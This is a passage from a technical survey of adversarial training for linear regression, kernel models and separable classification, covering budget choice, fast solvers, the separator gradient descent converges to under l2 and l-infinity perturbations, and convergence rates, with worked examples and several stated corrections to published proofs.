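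The bound for adversarial training has a second term, 80δ²‖β₀‖₁², which is large in practice and does not shrink as the noise decreases. For Gaussian features with variance one, the theorem requires a budget of about 3.8√(2 ln p / n). If a single feature with weight 1 carries all the signal and p is just above n, the second term alone exceeds the error of an all-zero model until there are more than 20,000 examples. The theorem therefore supports the scaling of the budget but gives little information about accuracy on small datasets.

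Xie and Huo (2024) improved the rate in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*. They assume only k true weights are nonzero and the data satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly means that the relevant features are not nearly redundant on the training inputs. The prediction error then falls like k log p / n, the rate the lasso achieves when the noise level is known.

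The square-root lasso, which minimises the root mean squared error plus κ‖β‖₁, also avoids estimating the noise. It corresponds to an attacker with a limit on the change to each column of X (one feature), whereas adversarial training limits the change to each row (one example). An attacker who spreads one budget over the whole dataset, as in Stefansson and colleagues, also leads to the square-root lasso when the attack norm is ℓ∞.

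### Why the recommended budget does not interpolate noisy data

With noisy outputs, the budget in the theorem eventually exceeds δ̄ as n grows, provided that log p grows more slowly than n and ‖β₀‖₁ stays bounded. Ribeiro and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If the budget were at most δ̄, the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator would minimise the attacked loss, and the prediction-error bound would apply to it. But an interpolator reproduces the noise, so its predictions on the training inputs differ from the noiseless outputs by ε, which gives a prediction error of ‖ε‖₂²/n, or about σ². The bound tends to zero under the conditions above, so it eventually falls below σ², which is a contradiction.

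This argument depends on noise. Ribeiro and colleagues' 2024 work on solvers turns the theorem into a default rule without the conservative factor of 3. They draw many random Gaussian vectors ε, compute ‖Xᵀε‖_∞/‖ε‖₁ for each, and set δ to the 95th percentile. This ratio is the budget at which the weights reach zero when the outputs are ε, so the rule gives zero weights about 95% of the time when the outputs are pure Gaussian noise.

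For 100 examples and 1,000 independent Gaussian features, the default budget is about 0.5. This is below the threshold of about 0.80 in the earlier noiseless example of that size, so training with the default budget would still interpolate that example's data.

### Budgets on real data

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the choice of budget on the data from 504 wheat lines. With 1,000 genetic features, and with the penalty and budget set by grid search, both the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training clearly outperformed the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator. As the number of features grew, the three methods became similarly accurate, so giving up the exact fit helped less.

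They also tried a budget based on the theorem, replacing the unknown noise with a random Gaussian vector. It performed about as well as a lasso whose penalty they chose by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. But they had found the theorem's factor of 3 too conservative and replaced it with an empirically chosen 0.5. The experiment therefore supports choosing the budget without estimating the noise, though some tuning was still involved.

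The later default rule is a better test because it uses the same factor everywhere. On wheat data with 55,067 features, the model fitted with this rule explained 35% of the variance in the trait, compared with 38% for the cross-validated lasso, a small difference given the uncertainty in both figures. The next table gives Ribeiro and colleagues' R², the share of variance explained on test data, for seven other datasets, all with more examples than features. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the mean.

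| Dataset | Default budget, no attack | Lasso, no attack | Default budget, attack with δ = 0.2 | Lasso, attack with δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Diamonds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House sales | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Pollution | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| US crime | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Wine | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

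Without an attack, adversarial training with the default budget matched the lasso or did slightly worse, but it needed no cross-validation. Under attack, it did better than the lasso on every dataset. This second comparison gives adversarial training an advantage, because cross-validation chose the lasso penalty for accuracy on unperturbed data. A larger penalty would also have reduced the ℓ1 norm of the lasso's coefficients, and so the damage from the attack.

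In their 2023 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues found that training with the same budget as the expected attack does not always give the lowest adversarial risk on new data. If the outputs are pure noise, for example, zero weights are best against every attack, but training with any positive budget below δ̄ fits the noise exactly. Preventing this overfitting requires a larger training budget, however weak the expected attack.

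The choice of budget also depends on the model's purpose. In their 2025 work on kernels, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest shrinking the budget in proportion to 1/√n as the dataset size n grows if the goal is accuracy on unperturbed data. If the goal is robustness, they suggest keeping it proportional to the size of the expected attack, even as n grows.

### Faster solvers

General-purpose convex solvers become slow when there are many features. The reweighted ridge regressions of Ribeiro and colleagues rest on an identity for positive numbers a and b:

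(a + b)² = the minimum over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η).

The minimum is at η = a/(a + b). With a = |r_i| and b = δ‖β‖₂, 1/η is the weight the solver puts on example i. Once these weights are fixed, the problem for ℓ2 attacks is a ridge regression. For ℓ∞ attacks, a version of the identity with more terms gives each feature its own ridge penalty, proportional to 1/|β_j|. A coefficient that is already small therefore gets a larger penalty in the next round, which drives it towards zero.

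When p exceeds n, each exact ridge solution takes on the order of n²p + n³ operations. For large problems, solving approximately with conjugate gradients avoids the n³ term. With the tiny stabilising constant, the procedure provably converges to the minimum of a slightly smoothed loss.

On the full set of 55,067 wheat features, the solver finished in under five minutes, while the general-purpose package CVXPY had not converged after a day. In a separate comparison with 30,000 weights, the solver took 42 seconds, while CVXPY took 165 seconds with its default solver and 100 seconds with the commercial solver MOSEK.

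For classification, adding a variable t in place of the norm turns adversarial training into minimising the average of ℓ(y_i x_i·β − t) subject to t ≥ δ‖β‖_*. This moves the kink in the norm out of the loss and into the constraint, so gradient descent can minimise a smooth function, projecting back onto the allowed set after each step. The projection takes about p operations for ℓ2 attacks and p log p for ℓ∞ attacks.

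After k steps, the gap to the minimum loss is of order 1/k, or 1/k² with an accelerated version, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on the original loss. These standard guarantees assume that a minimiser exists, so they do not apply directly to separable data with a budget below the largest margin γ, where there is no minimiser.

### Kernel models with perturbed features

A kernel model is linear in features φ(x) of the input, possibly infinitely many of them. These features need not be computed explicitly, because the model uses only the kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). If an attacker perturbs the raw input, finding the worst attack is generally intractable. If the attacker instead moves φ(x) by a vector of length at most δ, as in the kernel version of Ribeiro and colleagues, the loss keeps its closed form, (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector in feature space.

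This loss is an upper bound on the error from every input attack that moves the features by at most δ, so it gives a guarantee against those attacks. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖₂²), the squared distance between two feature vectors is 2 − 2k(x, x′). The guarantee therefore covers input perturbations with

‖Δx‖₂ ≤ √( (1/c) ln(2/(2 − δ²)) ), for δ < √2.

The published formula has δ where it should have δ², because its derivation omits the square on the distance. For δ = 0.1 and c = 1, the published radius is 0.23 and the correct one is 0.07, so the guarantee is about three times weaker than stated.

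The algorithm solves the same series of reweighted ridge regressions, now with kernels. Each round takes on the order of n³ operations, and a few rounds are usually enough.

The same choice of budget also applies to kernel methods. For kernels with k(x, x) = 1 and Gaussian noise, adversarial training with a budget proportional to 1/√n has a prediction error on the training inputs of at most order σ‖f₀‖/√n for large n, where f₀ is the true function. Kernel ridge regression has a bound of the same order if its penalty is tuned to the ratio σ/‖f₀‖. If the penalty is proportional to 1/√n and set without knowing that ratio, the bound is of order (σ² + ‖f₀‖²)/√n, which is about ten times larger when σ = 0.1 and ‖f₀‖ = 1. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ by less.

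In simulations, adversarial training with the default budget did nearly as well as cross-validated kernel ridge regression on a smooth target, but adapted less well to a non-smooth one. With the Matérn-5/2 kernel, a standard choice, its test error on the non-smooth target fell like n^(−0.37), compared with n^(−0.63) for cross-validated ridge regression.

On the abalone data, which relate the age of a shellfish to eight physical measurements, the default adversarial model and kernel ridge regression both had an R² of 0.57 without an attack. Under an ℓ2 input attack with a budget of 0.1, the adversarial model scored 0.39 and kernel ridge regression 0.26. Under an ℓ∞ attack with the same budget, they scored 0.13 and −0.16. Raising the feature budget to 0.1 improved the adversarial model's ℓ∞ score to 0.30 but reduced its score without an attack to 0.38.

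Kernel models trained directly on input attacks scored only 0.27 under the ℓ2 attack, hardly better than ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature version is easier to optimise. This is plausible because the abalone data have thousands of examples and only eight inputs, so a model that minimised the attacked training loss should also do well under the same attack on new data. The low score is therefore stronger evidence that the input-attack problem is hard to solve than that input attacks make a worse training target.

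## Classification: which separator gradient-based adversarial training approaches

In regression, when the attack budget is small but positive, any algorithm that minimises the attacked loss finds the interpolator with the smallest dual norm. In classification on separable data, the attacked loss has no minimiser when the budget is small, so the separator depends on the algorithm as well as the attack. Gradient descent approaches a separator that balances the margin in the attack norm against the margin in ℓ2.

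### When the data stay separable under attack

Let z_i = y_i x_i, the input multiplied by its label, so that β classifies example i correctly when z_i·β > 0. The largest margin in the attack norm is then

γ = max over β ≠ 0 of min over i of z_i·β / ‖β‖_*.

The worst attack lowers every score by δ‖β‖_*, so a robust interpolator exists exactly when δ < γ.

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) rewrites this condition as a limit on the weights. The data are separable under attack if some β with ‖β‖_* ≤ 1/δ gives every example a score above 1. A stronger attack means a larger δ, which lowers the limit on ‖β‖_* and makes the classes harder to separate.

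By duality, γ is also the distance in the attack norm from the origin to the convex hull of the z_i, the set of all their weighted averages. The data are separable under attack as long as this hull does not touch the ball of radius δ around the origin in the same norm. For an ℓ∞ attack, the ball is a cube.

Overparameterized data can stay separable under fairly strong attacks. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi studied two Gaussian classes with opposite means, letting n and p grow in proportion. They proved that there is a sharp threshold for n/p. Below it the data are separable under attack with probability tending to one, and above it with probability tending to zero. For isotropic features and ℓ2 attacks, as the two means merge and the labels become pure noise, their condition reduces to

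n/p < 1 / E[(δ + g)₊²],

where g is a standard Gaussian variable and (·)₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is 2 without an attack, 0.52 for δ = 1 and 0.10 for δ = 3. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, a linear classifier can therefore fit random labels and withstand every ℓ2 perturbation of length up to about 3, roughly a tenth of the typical input length. Robust interpolation of the training set is no evidence that the labels carry any signal.

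For regression on the ±1 labels, the interpolation threshold δ̄ is at most γ. The minimum-norm interpolator β̂ gives every example a score of exactly 1, so its margin is 1/‖β̂‖_*. The earlier bound δ̄‖β̂‖_* ≤ average |y_i| = 1 then implies δ̄ ≤ 1/‖β̂‖_* ≤ γ. Adversarially trained regression therefore returns a robust interpolator for any budget below δ̄.

### Budgets above γ

For the exponential loss, the attack multiplies the whole training loss by one factor. If F₀ is the ordinary loss and F the attacked loss,

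F(β) = (1/n) Σ_i exp(−z_i·β + δ‖β‖_*) = exp(δ‖β‖_*) F₀(β),

and therefore ln F = ln F₀ + δ‖β‖_*. Adversarial training adds a dual-norm penalty to the logarithm of the ordinary loss.

For any weights β, at least one example has a score of at most γ‖β‖_*, so ln F₀ is at least −γ‖β‖_* − ln n. If δ > γ, the penalty outgrows any decrease in ln F₀ for large enough weights, so the minimum lies at finite weights. If δ = γ, the loss is always at least 1/n.

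When δ > γ, adversarial training has the same minimiser β̂ as ordinary training with a penalty κ‖β‖_*, for a suitable κ. Comparing the first-order conditions of the two problems gives κ = δF₀(β̂). The formula in Li and colleagues' proof uses the attacked loss F(β̂) instead of F₀(β̂), which makes κ too large by a factor of exp(δ‖β̂‖_*).

They also state that the minimiser is unique, which is true for ℓ2 attacks but not always for ℓ∞ attacks. For example, with inputs (3, 3) and (1, 1), both labelled +1, and an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5 (above γ = 1), the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights when both are non-negative. Every such pair with sum (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.55 is therefore a minimiser.

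As the budget δ grows further, the weights reach zero once δ ≥ ‖z̄‖, where z̄ is the average of the z_i. This is because the gradient of F₀ at β = 0 is −z̄, and a penalty of strength δ outweighs it exactly when ‖z̄‖ ≤ δ. The threshold is the same for regression on ±1 labels, where ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁ = ‖z̄‖. The range between γ and ‖z̄‖ can be narrow. For random labels and isotropic features with p = 10n, it runs from about 3.0 to 3.16 under ℓ2 attacks.

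### The limit of gradient descent

Below γ, Li, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, the published version of their 2019 paper, identified the direction that gradient descent approaches. Their algorithm starts from β = 0 and repeats two operations:

1. Find a perturbation u of unit size with u·β = ‖β‖_*, and move each input to x_i − δy_i u, the worst position for the current weights. This shifts every z_i by the same vector, −δu.
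2. Hold these perturbations fixed and take one gradient step on the loss of the perturbed examples, which changes β by (η/n) Σ_i exp(−(z_i − δu)·β)(z_i − δu), where η is the step size.

At the first step the weights are zero and no perturbation affects the loss, so the algorithm uses the original inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The loss is exponential.
- The attack in the first operation is exact, which the closed form makes possible.
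- Every step uses all n examples.
- The inputs have ℓ2 norm at most 1. The first step size is 1, and later steps have a constant size small enough for the loss to fall every time.
- The budget δ is below γ.

Under these assumptions, the direction of β converges to that of the solution of

minimise ‖β‖₂ subject to y_i x_i·β ≥ 1 + δ‖β‖_* for every i.

With δ = 0 this is the classical support vector machine. With a positive budget, every example must still have a score of at least 1 after the attack. Rescaling β turns the problem into maximising the robust margin, and its largest value is

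ρ = max over ‖β‖₂ = 1 of min over i of (z_i·β − δ‖β‖_*).

ρ is the ℓ2 distance from the boundary to the nearest training point after the attacker has applied the worst-case perturbation to every point. The attack norm limits the size of the perturbations, but the distance is measured in ℓ2 because gradient descent is steepest descent in the ℓ2 norm. Geometrically, ρ is the length of the shortest segment from the attack ball to the hull of the z_i, and the weights turn to point along that segment.

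For an ℓ2 attack, ‖β‖_* is 1 for every β with ‖β‖₂ = 1. The attack lowers every separator's margin by the same amount, δ, so the ordinary maximum ℓ2-margin separator remains the best. Ordinary gradient descent already approaches this separator, which *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) notes is the most robust to ℓ2 perturbations. An ℓ2 budget below γ can change how fast training approaches the separator, but it doesn't change the limiting separator or its accuracy on new data. *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* proves convergence to the original maximum-margin direction for deep linear networks too, where the weight vector is a product of several matrices.

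Li and colleagues say that their analysis extends to smooth losses with a tight exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi state the same limit for the logistic, exponential and hinge losses, but the claim is false for the hinge loss. The hinge loss equals max(0, 1 − score), so gradient descent stops once every score reaches 1. For example, with no attack and the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 1), both labeled +1, gradient descent with very small steps from zero stops at (1, 1/7), whereas the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0).

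### A margin in a mixture of two norms

Li and colleagues also showed that the limiting separator minimises a sum of two norms. The weight on the dual norm can be found explicitly. Suppose β gives every example a score of at least 1. Its robust margin cannot exceed ρ, so 1 − δ‖β‖_* ≤ ρ‖β‖₂, or

ρ‖β‖₂ + δ‖β‖_* ≥ 1.

The best separator, scaled so that its smallest score is 1, turns this into an equality. It therefore solves

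minimise ‖β‖₂ + (δ/ρ)‖β‖_* subject to y_i x_i·β ≥ 1 for every i.

The sum of the two norms is also a norm, and the solution maximizes the margin measured in the dual of that norm. For an ℓ∞ attack, the unit ball of the dual norm is a cube with rounded edges and corners.

The ratio δ/ρ increases with the budget δ, because ρ shrinks as δ grows. At δ = 0, only the ℓ2 norm matters. As δ approaches γ, ρ goes to zero, the dual norm dominates, and the limiting separator approaches the maximum margin in the attack norm. If several separators attain that margin, it approaches the one with the largest ℓ2 margin. Increasing the budget never lowers the limiting separator's attack-norm margin and never raises its ℓ2 margin.

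### Two points under ℓ∞ attacks

The point (2, 1) with label +1 and the point (−2, −1) with label −1 both have z = (2, 1), so the hull is a single point, and its ℓ∞ distance from the origin is γ = 2.

For non-negative weights (a, b), the attacked score of both examples is

2a + b − δ(a + b) = (2 − δ)a + (1 − δ)b.

If δ < 1, both coefficients are positive, and among weights of ℓ2 length 1 the score is largest in the direction (2 − δ, 1 − δ). If 1 ≤ δ < 2, a positive second weight can't help, because the attacker can cancel the second feature. A negative second weight lowers the score even before the attack. The best direction is therefore (1, 0).

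| ℓ∞ budget | Limiting direction | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 7/4 = 1.75 | 2.21 |
| From 1 up to 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

For example, the ℓ∞ margin of (3, 1) is (2 × 3 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 7/4. At δ = 0.5, ρ is √2.5 ≈ 1.58, so the ℓ1 norm has a weight of about 0.32 in the mixture.

With δ = 0.5, the first step of the algorithm moves the weights along (2, 1). Both weights are then positive, so the attacker subtracts 0.5 from each entry of z, and every later step is a multiple of (1.5, 0.5). As the sum of these later steps grows, the first step matters less and less, so the direction of the weights tends to (3, 1).

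For every budget δ below γ, the theorem guarantees that adversarial training converges to a separator whose margin in the attack norm is greater than δ, but not necessarily the maximum. In the middle row of the table, the limit (3, 1) withstands every attack within the budget of 0.5, but its ℓ∞ margin is 1.75, while (1, 0) has a margin of 2. With gradient descent, adversarial training maximises the attack-norm margin in general only for ℓ2 attacks or as δ approaches γ. On particular datasets it can do so at smaller budgets, as it does here from δ = 1.

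Li and colleagues give a counterexample of the same kind, with the points (10, 1) and (−10, −1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The limiting direction is (19, 1), which lies between the maximum ℓ2-margin direction (10, 1) and the maximum ℓ∞-margin direction (1, 0).

Their main experiment with ℓ∞ attacks could not have revealed the difference. It used the points (−0.5, 1) and (2, 1) with label +1, and (−0.5, −1) and (−0.75, −1) with label −1. On these data, the separator (0, 1) has the largest ℓ2 and ℓ∞ margins and the largest robust margin at the budget of 0.5, so convergence to (0, 1) fits all three descriptions of the limit.

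### Why the weights turn towards this separator

The proof starts from the angle between each step and the best separator. Let u* be the vector of ℓ2 length 1 whose robust margin is ρ. The negative gradient of the attacked loss is an average of the perturbed examples, each multiplied by its own loss. Every perturbed example is still within the budget, so its score under u* is at least ρ. Hence, for any β at which the loss is differentiable,

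−∇F(β)·u* ≥ ρF(β) > 0.

Every step therefore makes an acute angle with u*. Since u* has length 1, we also have ‖∇F(β)‖₂ ≥ ρF(β), so the gradient of ln F has length at least ρ everywhere.

The norm ‖β‖₂ must then grow without bound, because the attacked loss goes to zero along the path but is positive at every finite β. Li and colleagues show that the loss goes to zero by using the convexity of F to compare the weights after t steps with the point (ln t/ρ)u*, where the loss is at most 1/t.

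The same inequality fixes the direction. In the limit of very small steps, moving the weights by a distance s in the direction of steepest descent lowers ln F by at least ρs. The path from zero to β is at least ‖β‖₂ long and F(0) = 1, so F(β) ≤ exp(−ρ‖β‖₂). The loss on one example is at most nF(β), which means that every attacked score is at least ρ‖β‖₂ − ln n. Dividing by ‖β‖₂ gives

robust margin of β ≥ ρ − (ln n)/‖β‖₂.

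The last term vanishes as the weights grow, and no separator has a robust margin above ρ, so the robust margin tends to ρ. Only u* attains ρ, because minimising ‖β‖₂ over a convex set has a single solution. The direction of β therefore converges to u*. With small but finite steps, a different constant replaces ln n.

The optimality conditions of the constrained problem give a more intuitive account. The weights are a sum of perturbed examples with positive coefficients. As in training without an attack, the examples with the lowest scores eventually contribute almost all of each gradient. If the direction has a limit, that limit must, after rescaling, have the form

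β = Σ_i a_i(z_i − δu),

with a_i ≥ 0, and a_i = 0 for every example whose attacked score is not the lowest. Here u is a perturbation of size at most 1 with u·β = ‖β‖_*. These are exactly the conditions that characterise the solution of the constrained problem. Li and colleagues present this argument only as intuition, since it assumes that a limit exists.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the formula determines each feature's weight in the limit from the average of y_i x_ij, taken with the coefficients a_i rescaled to sum to 1. Feature j keeps a nonzero weight only if this average is larger than δ in absolute value, and its weight is then proportional to the average moved towards zero by δ. In the two-point example with δ = 0.5, this shift turns (2, 1) into (1.5, 0.5).

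When there are many weak features, a small attack budget can change the separator drastically. Feng and Paudice construct a dataset with one example, labelled +1, whose first feature is 2 and whose other q² features are all 1/q. They use it to study convergence, but it also illustrates this effect. With q = 100, there are 10,000 weak features of size 0.01. Without an attack, gradient descent follows the direction of the input, whose ℓ∞ margin is 5/102 ≈ 0.05. With any ℓ∞ budget from 0.01 up to 2, the limit is (1, 0, …, 0), whose ℓ∞ margin is 2, about 40 times as large. The ℓ2 margin falls only from 2.24 to 2.

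### From smooth norms to exact ℓ∞ attacks

Li and colleagues state their finite-step theorem for all ℓq attacks with q strictly between 1 and infinity, but their proof has a gap when q is above 2. To ensure that the loss falls at every step, they bound the curvature of the dual norm, and this bound fails for those q. Under an ℓ4 attack, for instance, the dual norm is ℓ4/3, whose curvature becomes infinite as a weight passes through zero.

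For ℓ∞ attacks, they replace each |β_j| in the ℓ1 norm with √(β_j² + λ), which is smooth for λ > 0. They prove convergence for each fixed λ and then let λ go to zero. This takes the number of steps to infinity before λ goes to zero, whereas an exact attack has λ = 0 from the start. They do not prove that the order of these limits makes no difference, and the step size their proof allows goes to zero along with λ.

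Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) later proved convergence to the same limit without smoothing the norm, in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*. Their theorem applies to gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the exponential loss, with exact ℓ∞ attacks and any initial weights.

Feng and Paudice then proved this result for gradient descent with the logistic loss and exact ℓ∞ attacks. At β_j = 0, where |β_j| has no derivative, they set the derivative to zero, as PyTorch does. Their theorem allows any constant step size, whereas Li and colleagues' theorem bounds the step size by a quantity that can shrink like exp(−δ√p). Here δ√p is the ℓ2 length of the largest ℓ∞ perturbation, so the bound is most restrictive when perturbations can be much longer than the inputs, whose length is at most 1.

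With large steps the loss can rise, so a proof cannot assume that it falls at every step. Feng and Paudice instead compare the weights with a reference point that moves outward, mainly along the best separator. They show that the part of the weights perpendicular to that separator grows more slowly than the part along it, so the direction of the weights still converges to that of the separator.

A weight that is zero in the limiting direction may never settle at exactly zero during training. In the two-point example with δ strictly between 1 and 2, the attack pushes the second weight down whenever it is positive, and both the data and the attack push it up whenever it is negative. So the second weight keeps crossing zero, with oscillations that shrink towards zero as the loss falls, while the first weight grows without bound.

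## How fast adversarial training reaches a large margin

The limiting separators describe training as the number of steps goes to infinity. After a finite number of steps T, the margin may still be far from its limit. Under ℓ2 attacks, gradient descent approaches the same maximum-margin separator for every budget δ below γ, so the budget can change only how fast it does so.

That speed depends on how fast the weights grow. For ℓ2 attacks the best robust margin ρ is γ − δ, so the earlier bound on the robust margin becomes

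margin of β ≥ γ − (ln n)/‖β‖₂.

This holds when training starts from zero and takes very small steps, and larger steps only change the constant ln n. The bound no longer depends on the budget, and the guaranteed margin gets closer to γ as the norm of the weights grows.

### Why ordinary gradient descent slows down

Without an attack, a point with score s has exponential loss exp(−s), and the same factor scales its contribution to the gradient. As β grows along the maximum-margin separator, the lowest score is about γ‖β‖₂, so the steps shrink like exp(−γ‖β‖₂). After T steps, ‖β‖₂ is only about (ln T)/γ.

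This is why Soudry and colleagues found a logarithmic rate. *A refined primal-dual analysis of the implicit bias* (Ji, 2019) proves a rate of ln n/ln T and shows that its dependence on both n and T is tight. With 100 examples, γ = 1 and a step size of 1, the bound above guarantees a margin within 20% of the largest after about 10¹⁰ steps and within 10% after about 10²⁰, because halving the gap squares the number of steps needed.

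### How an attack keeps the gradients large

For the exponential loss, an ℓ2 attack multiplies the ordinary training loss F₀ by exp(δ‖β‖₂). Differentiating the product gives

∇F = exp(δ‖β‖₂) (∇F₀ + δF₀ β/‖β‖₂).

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient, enlarged by a factor that grows with the norm of the weights. The second term only shrinks the weights. The ordinary gradient decays like exp(−γ‖β‖₂), so the adversarial gradient decays like exp(−(γ − δ)‖β‖₂), as if the largest margin were γ − δ.

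A single training example at distance 1 from the origin shows the effect. The table gives the length of the weight vector when training starts from zero and uses the exponential loss with a step size of 1.

| ℓ2 budget | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 46 | 92 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 70 | 462 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 11 | 694 |

A perturbation budget δ very close to γ slows training at first. The first step uses the unperturbed example, but each later step increases the norm of the weights by at most γ − δ. The best budget therefore depends on how long training will run.

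At any fixed budget, the norm eventually grows like (ln T)/(γ − δ). This growth is still logarithmic, but it is faster than in ordinary training by a constant factor of γ/(γ − δ), which is 20 when δ = 0.95γ. Because the growth is logarithmic, even a constant factor can greatly reduce the number of steps needed to reach a given norm. With δ = 0.9, the weights reach length 46 in 10,000 steps, while ordinary gradient descent would need about 10²⁰.

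### Refitting with an arbitrary separator

Adversarial attacks do not speed up every training method. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, by Charles, Rajput and colleagues, considers a procedure that attacks the current separator, adds the perturbed points to the training set, and then picks any separator that correctly classifies all the original and perturbed points. In the worst case, this procedure runs for a number of rounds exponential in the number of features without reaching a given margin below δ.

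The proof needs only two training points, γe with label +1 and −γe with label −1, where e is a unit vector. The largest margin is γ. For a small target margin ε, take separators of the form

β_t = (ε/γ)e + √(1 − ε²/γ²) v_t,

where v_t is a unit vector perpendicular to e. Each of them has margin exactly ε. Attacking an earlier separator β_s moves the positive point to γe − δβ_s, and β_t still classifies that point correctly as long as

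v_t·v_s < ε(γ² − εδ) / (δ(γ² − ε²)).

The same condition covers the negative point. The fitting routine can therefore keep returning separators with margin ε until no new vector v_t is far enough from the earlier ones. A set of unit vectors with a minimum angle between them is called a spherical code, and the size of the largest such set grows exponentially with the dimension.

For γ = 1, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the vectors must be at least 62° apart. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so with 1,000 features, more than 10²³ vectors can be this far apart from each other. Each attack rules out only one bad separator and its close neighbours.

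The difficulty comes from the word "arbitrary". On these two points, gradient descent started from zero finds the maximum-margin separator in its first step, with or without an attack, and a support vector machine would find it too.

### Gradient steps on attacked data

Charles and colleagues also proved that gradient steps avoid this worst case. Their simplest argument uses the perceptron, a classical algorithm that adds y_i x_i to the weights whenever it misclassifies example i. The adversarial version updates whenever an attack can make it misclassify an example, and it uses the attacked point in place of x_i.

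Suppose all inputs have length at most 1. Each update then moves the weights by at least γ − δ along the best separator, so after k updates their length is at least k(γ − δ). But an update happens only when the attacked score is zero or negative, so it adds at most (1 + δ)² to the squared length. After k updates the length is therefore at most √k(1 + δ). Both can hold only if

k ≤ ((1 + δ)/(γ − δ))².

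After at most that many updates, every point withstands the attack, so the margin is at least δ. For γ = 1 and δ = 0.9, the bound is 361 updates.

For logistic regression, they showed that gradient descent on attacked inputs lowers the attacked loss at a rate of (ln T)²/T. Once the average attacked loss is below (ln 2)/n, no example can have a loss above ln 2, so every attacked score is non-negative and the margin is at least δ. They describe the number of steps as growing roughly like 1/(γ − δ)², ignoring other factors. However, when δ is close to γ, their theorem requires a step size proportional to γ − δ, which makes the bound on the number of steps grow roughly like n/(γ − δ)³.

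The stochastic version uses one random example per step. With high probability, the average of its weights reaches margin δ in a number of steps that also grows roughly like n/(γ − δ)³. These bounds are polynomial but can be large. With 100 examples, γ = 1 and δ = 0.9, the guarantee for full gradient descent takes effect only after about 100 million steps.

For comparison, they give an example in which ordinary gradient descent is exponentially slow. There is one training point, (1, 0) with label +1, and the weights start at (0, c). Gradient descent never changes the second weight, while the first grows only like ln T. They state that reaching margin δ takes at least exp(c/(1 − δ)) steps, but the last line of the proof reverses an inequality. The argument actually gives

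exp(cδ/√(1 − δ²)).

For c = 10 and δ = 0.9, this is about 930 million steps instead of the published 10⁴³. The number of steps still grows exponentially as δ approaches 1, but in 1/√(1 − δ).

The starting point causes all of the delay. Training from zero reaches the largest margin in the first step. The paper's upper bound for adversarial training does assume a start from zero, so the two results are not directly comparable. Running both methods from (0, 10) is a fairer test, and adversarial training is still much faster. With a step size of 1 and δ = 0.9, it reaches a margin of 0.91 after 13 steps. The loss under attack is steep because the starting weights fail under attack, and the attack also shrinks the second weight from 10 to 2.6.

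The experiments also began from poor or random weights. They used points on two circles and two species from the Iris flower data, with budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The margin rose quickly to about δ and then more slowly, which fits a guarantee that only covers margins up to δ. Larger budgets generally gave larger margins after the same number of steps.

### A budget tuned to the number of steps

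Li and colleagues obtained a faster rate for ℓ2 attacks by letting the budget δ depend on T. If γ − δ shrinks like 1/√T, ignoring logarithms, the norm of the weights grows like √T instead of ln T. The component of the weights perpendicular to the best separator stays bounded, so the distance between the direction of the weights and that of the best separator falls like 1/√T.

The loss on unperturbed data falls even faster, roughly like exp(−√T), compared with 1/T for ordinary gradient descent. This is mostly because the weight vector gets longer, which lowers the loss even when its direction stays the same.

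The theorem's stated budget makes γ − δ slightly too small, so the logarithm in the proof's lower bound on the norm is negative. Multiplying (γ − δ)² by e ln T repairs the proof and weakens the result only by logarithmic factors.

They also assume that the training points nearest the boundary span the whole input space, which is impossible when p exceeds n. But the margin result holds without this assumption. The earlier lower bound on ln F₀ implies that the attacked loss is at least exp(−(γ − δ)‖β‖₂)/n. Their upper bound on this loss is of order (ln T)²/(ηT(γ − δ)²) for step size η, so the weights must grow. With the tuned budget, the margin of an overparameterized model also comes within about 1/√T of γ, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on n.

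They tested the speed-up on the four points from their ℓ∞ experiment, for which γ = 1, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.95 and 25,000 steps. The loss on attacked data fell about as fast in adversarial training as the ordinary loss did in ordinary training. The loss on unperturbed data fell far faster under adversarial training, and the direction also converged faster, even though the step size was 0.1, compared with 1 for ordinary training. A rough calculation for these points gives a final distance from the best direction of about 0.03 with the attack and 0.11 without it.

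The experiment kept that budget fixed, so it shows the constant-factor gain but not the 1/√T rate. Getting the rate requires choosing δ within about 1/√T of γ, which means already knowing γ about as precisely as training will then achieve it. Computing γ means solving the support vector machine problem, which also gives the separator. If δ is above γ, the attacked loss has a finite minimiser and training converges to that instead. A practitioner could raise the budget in stages, since the margin reached so far never exceeds γ, but the theorem does not cover such a schedule.

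### The same speed without an attack

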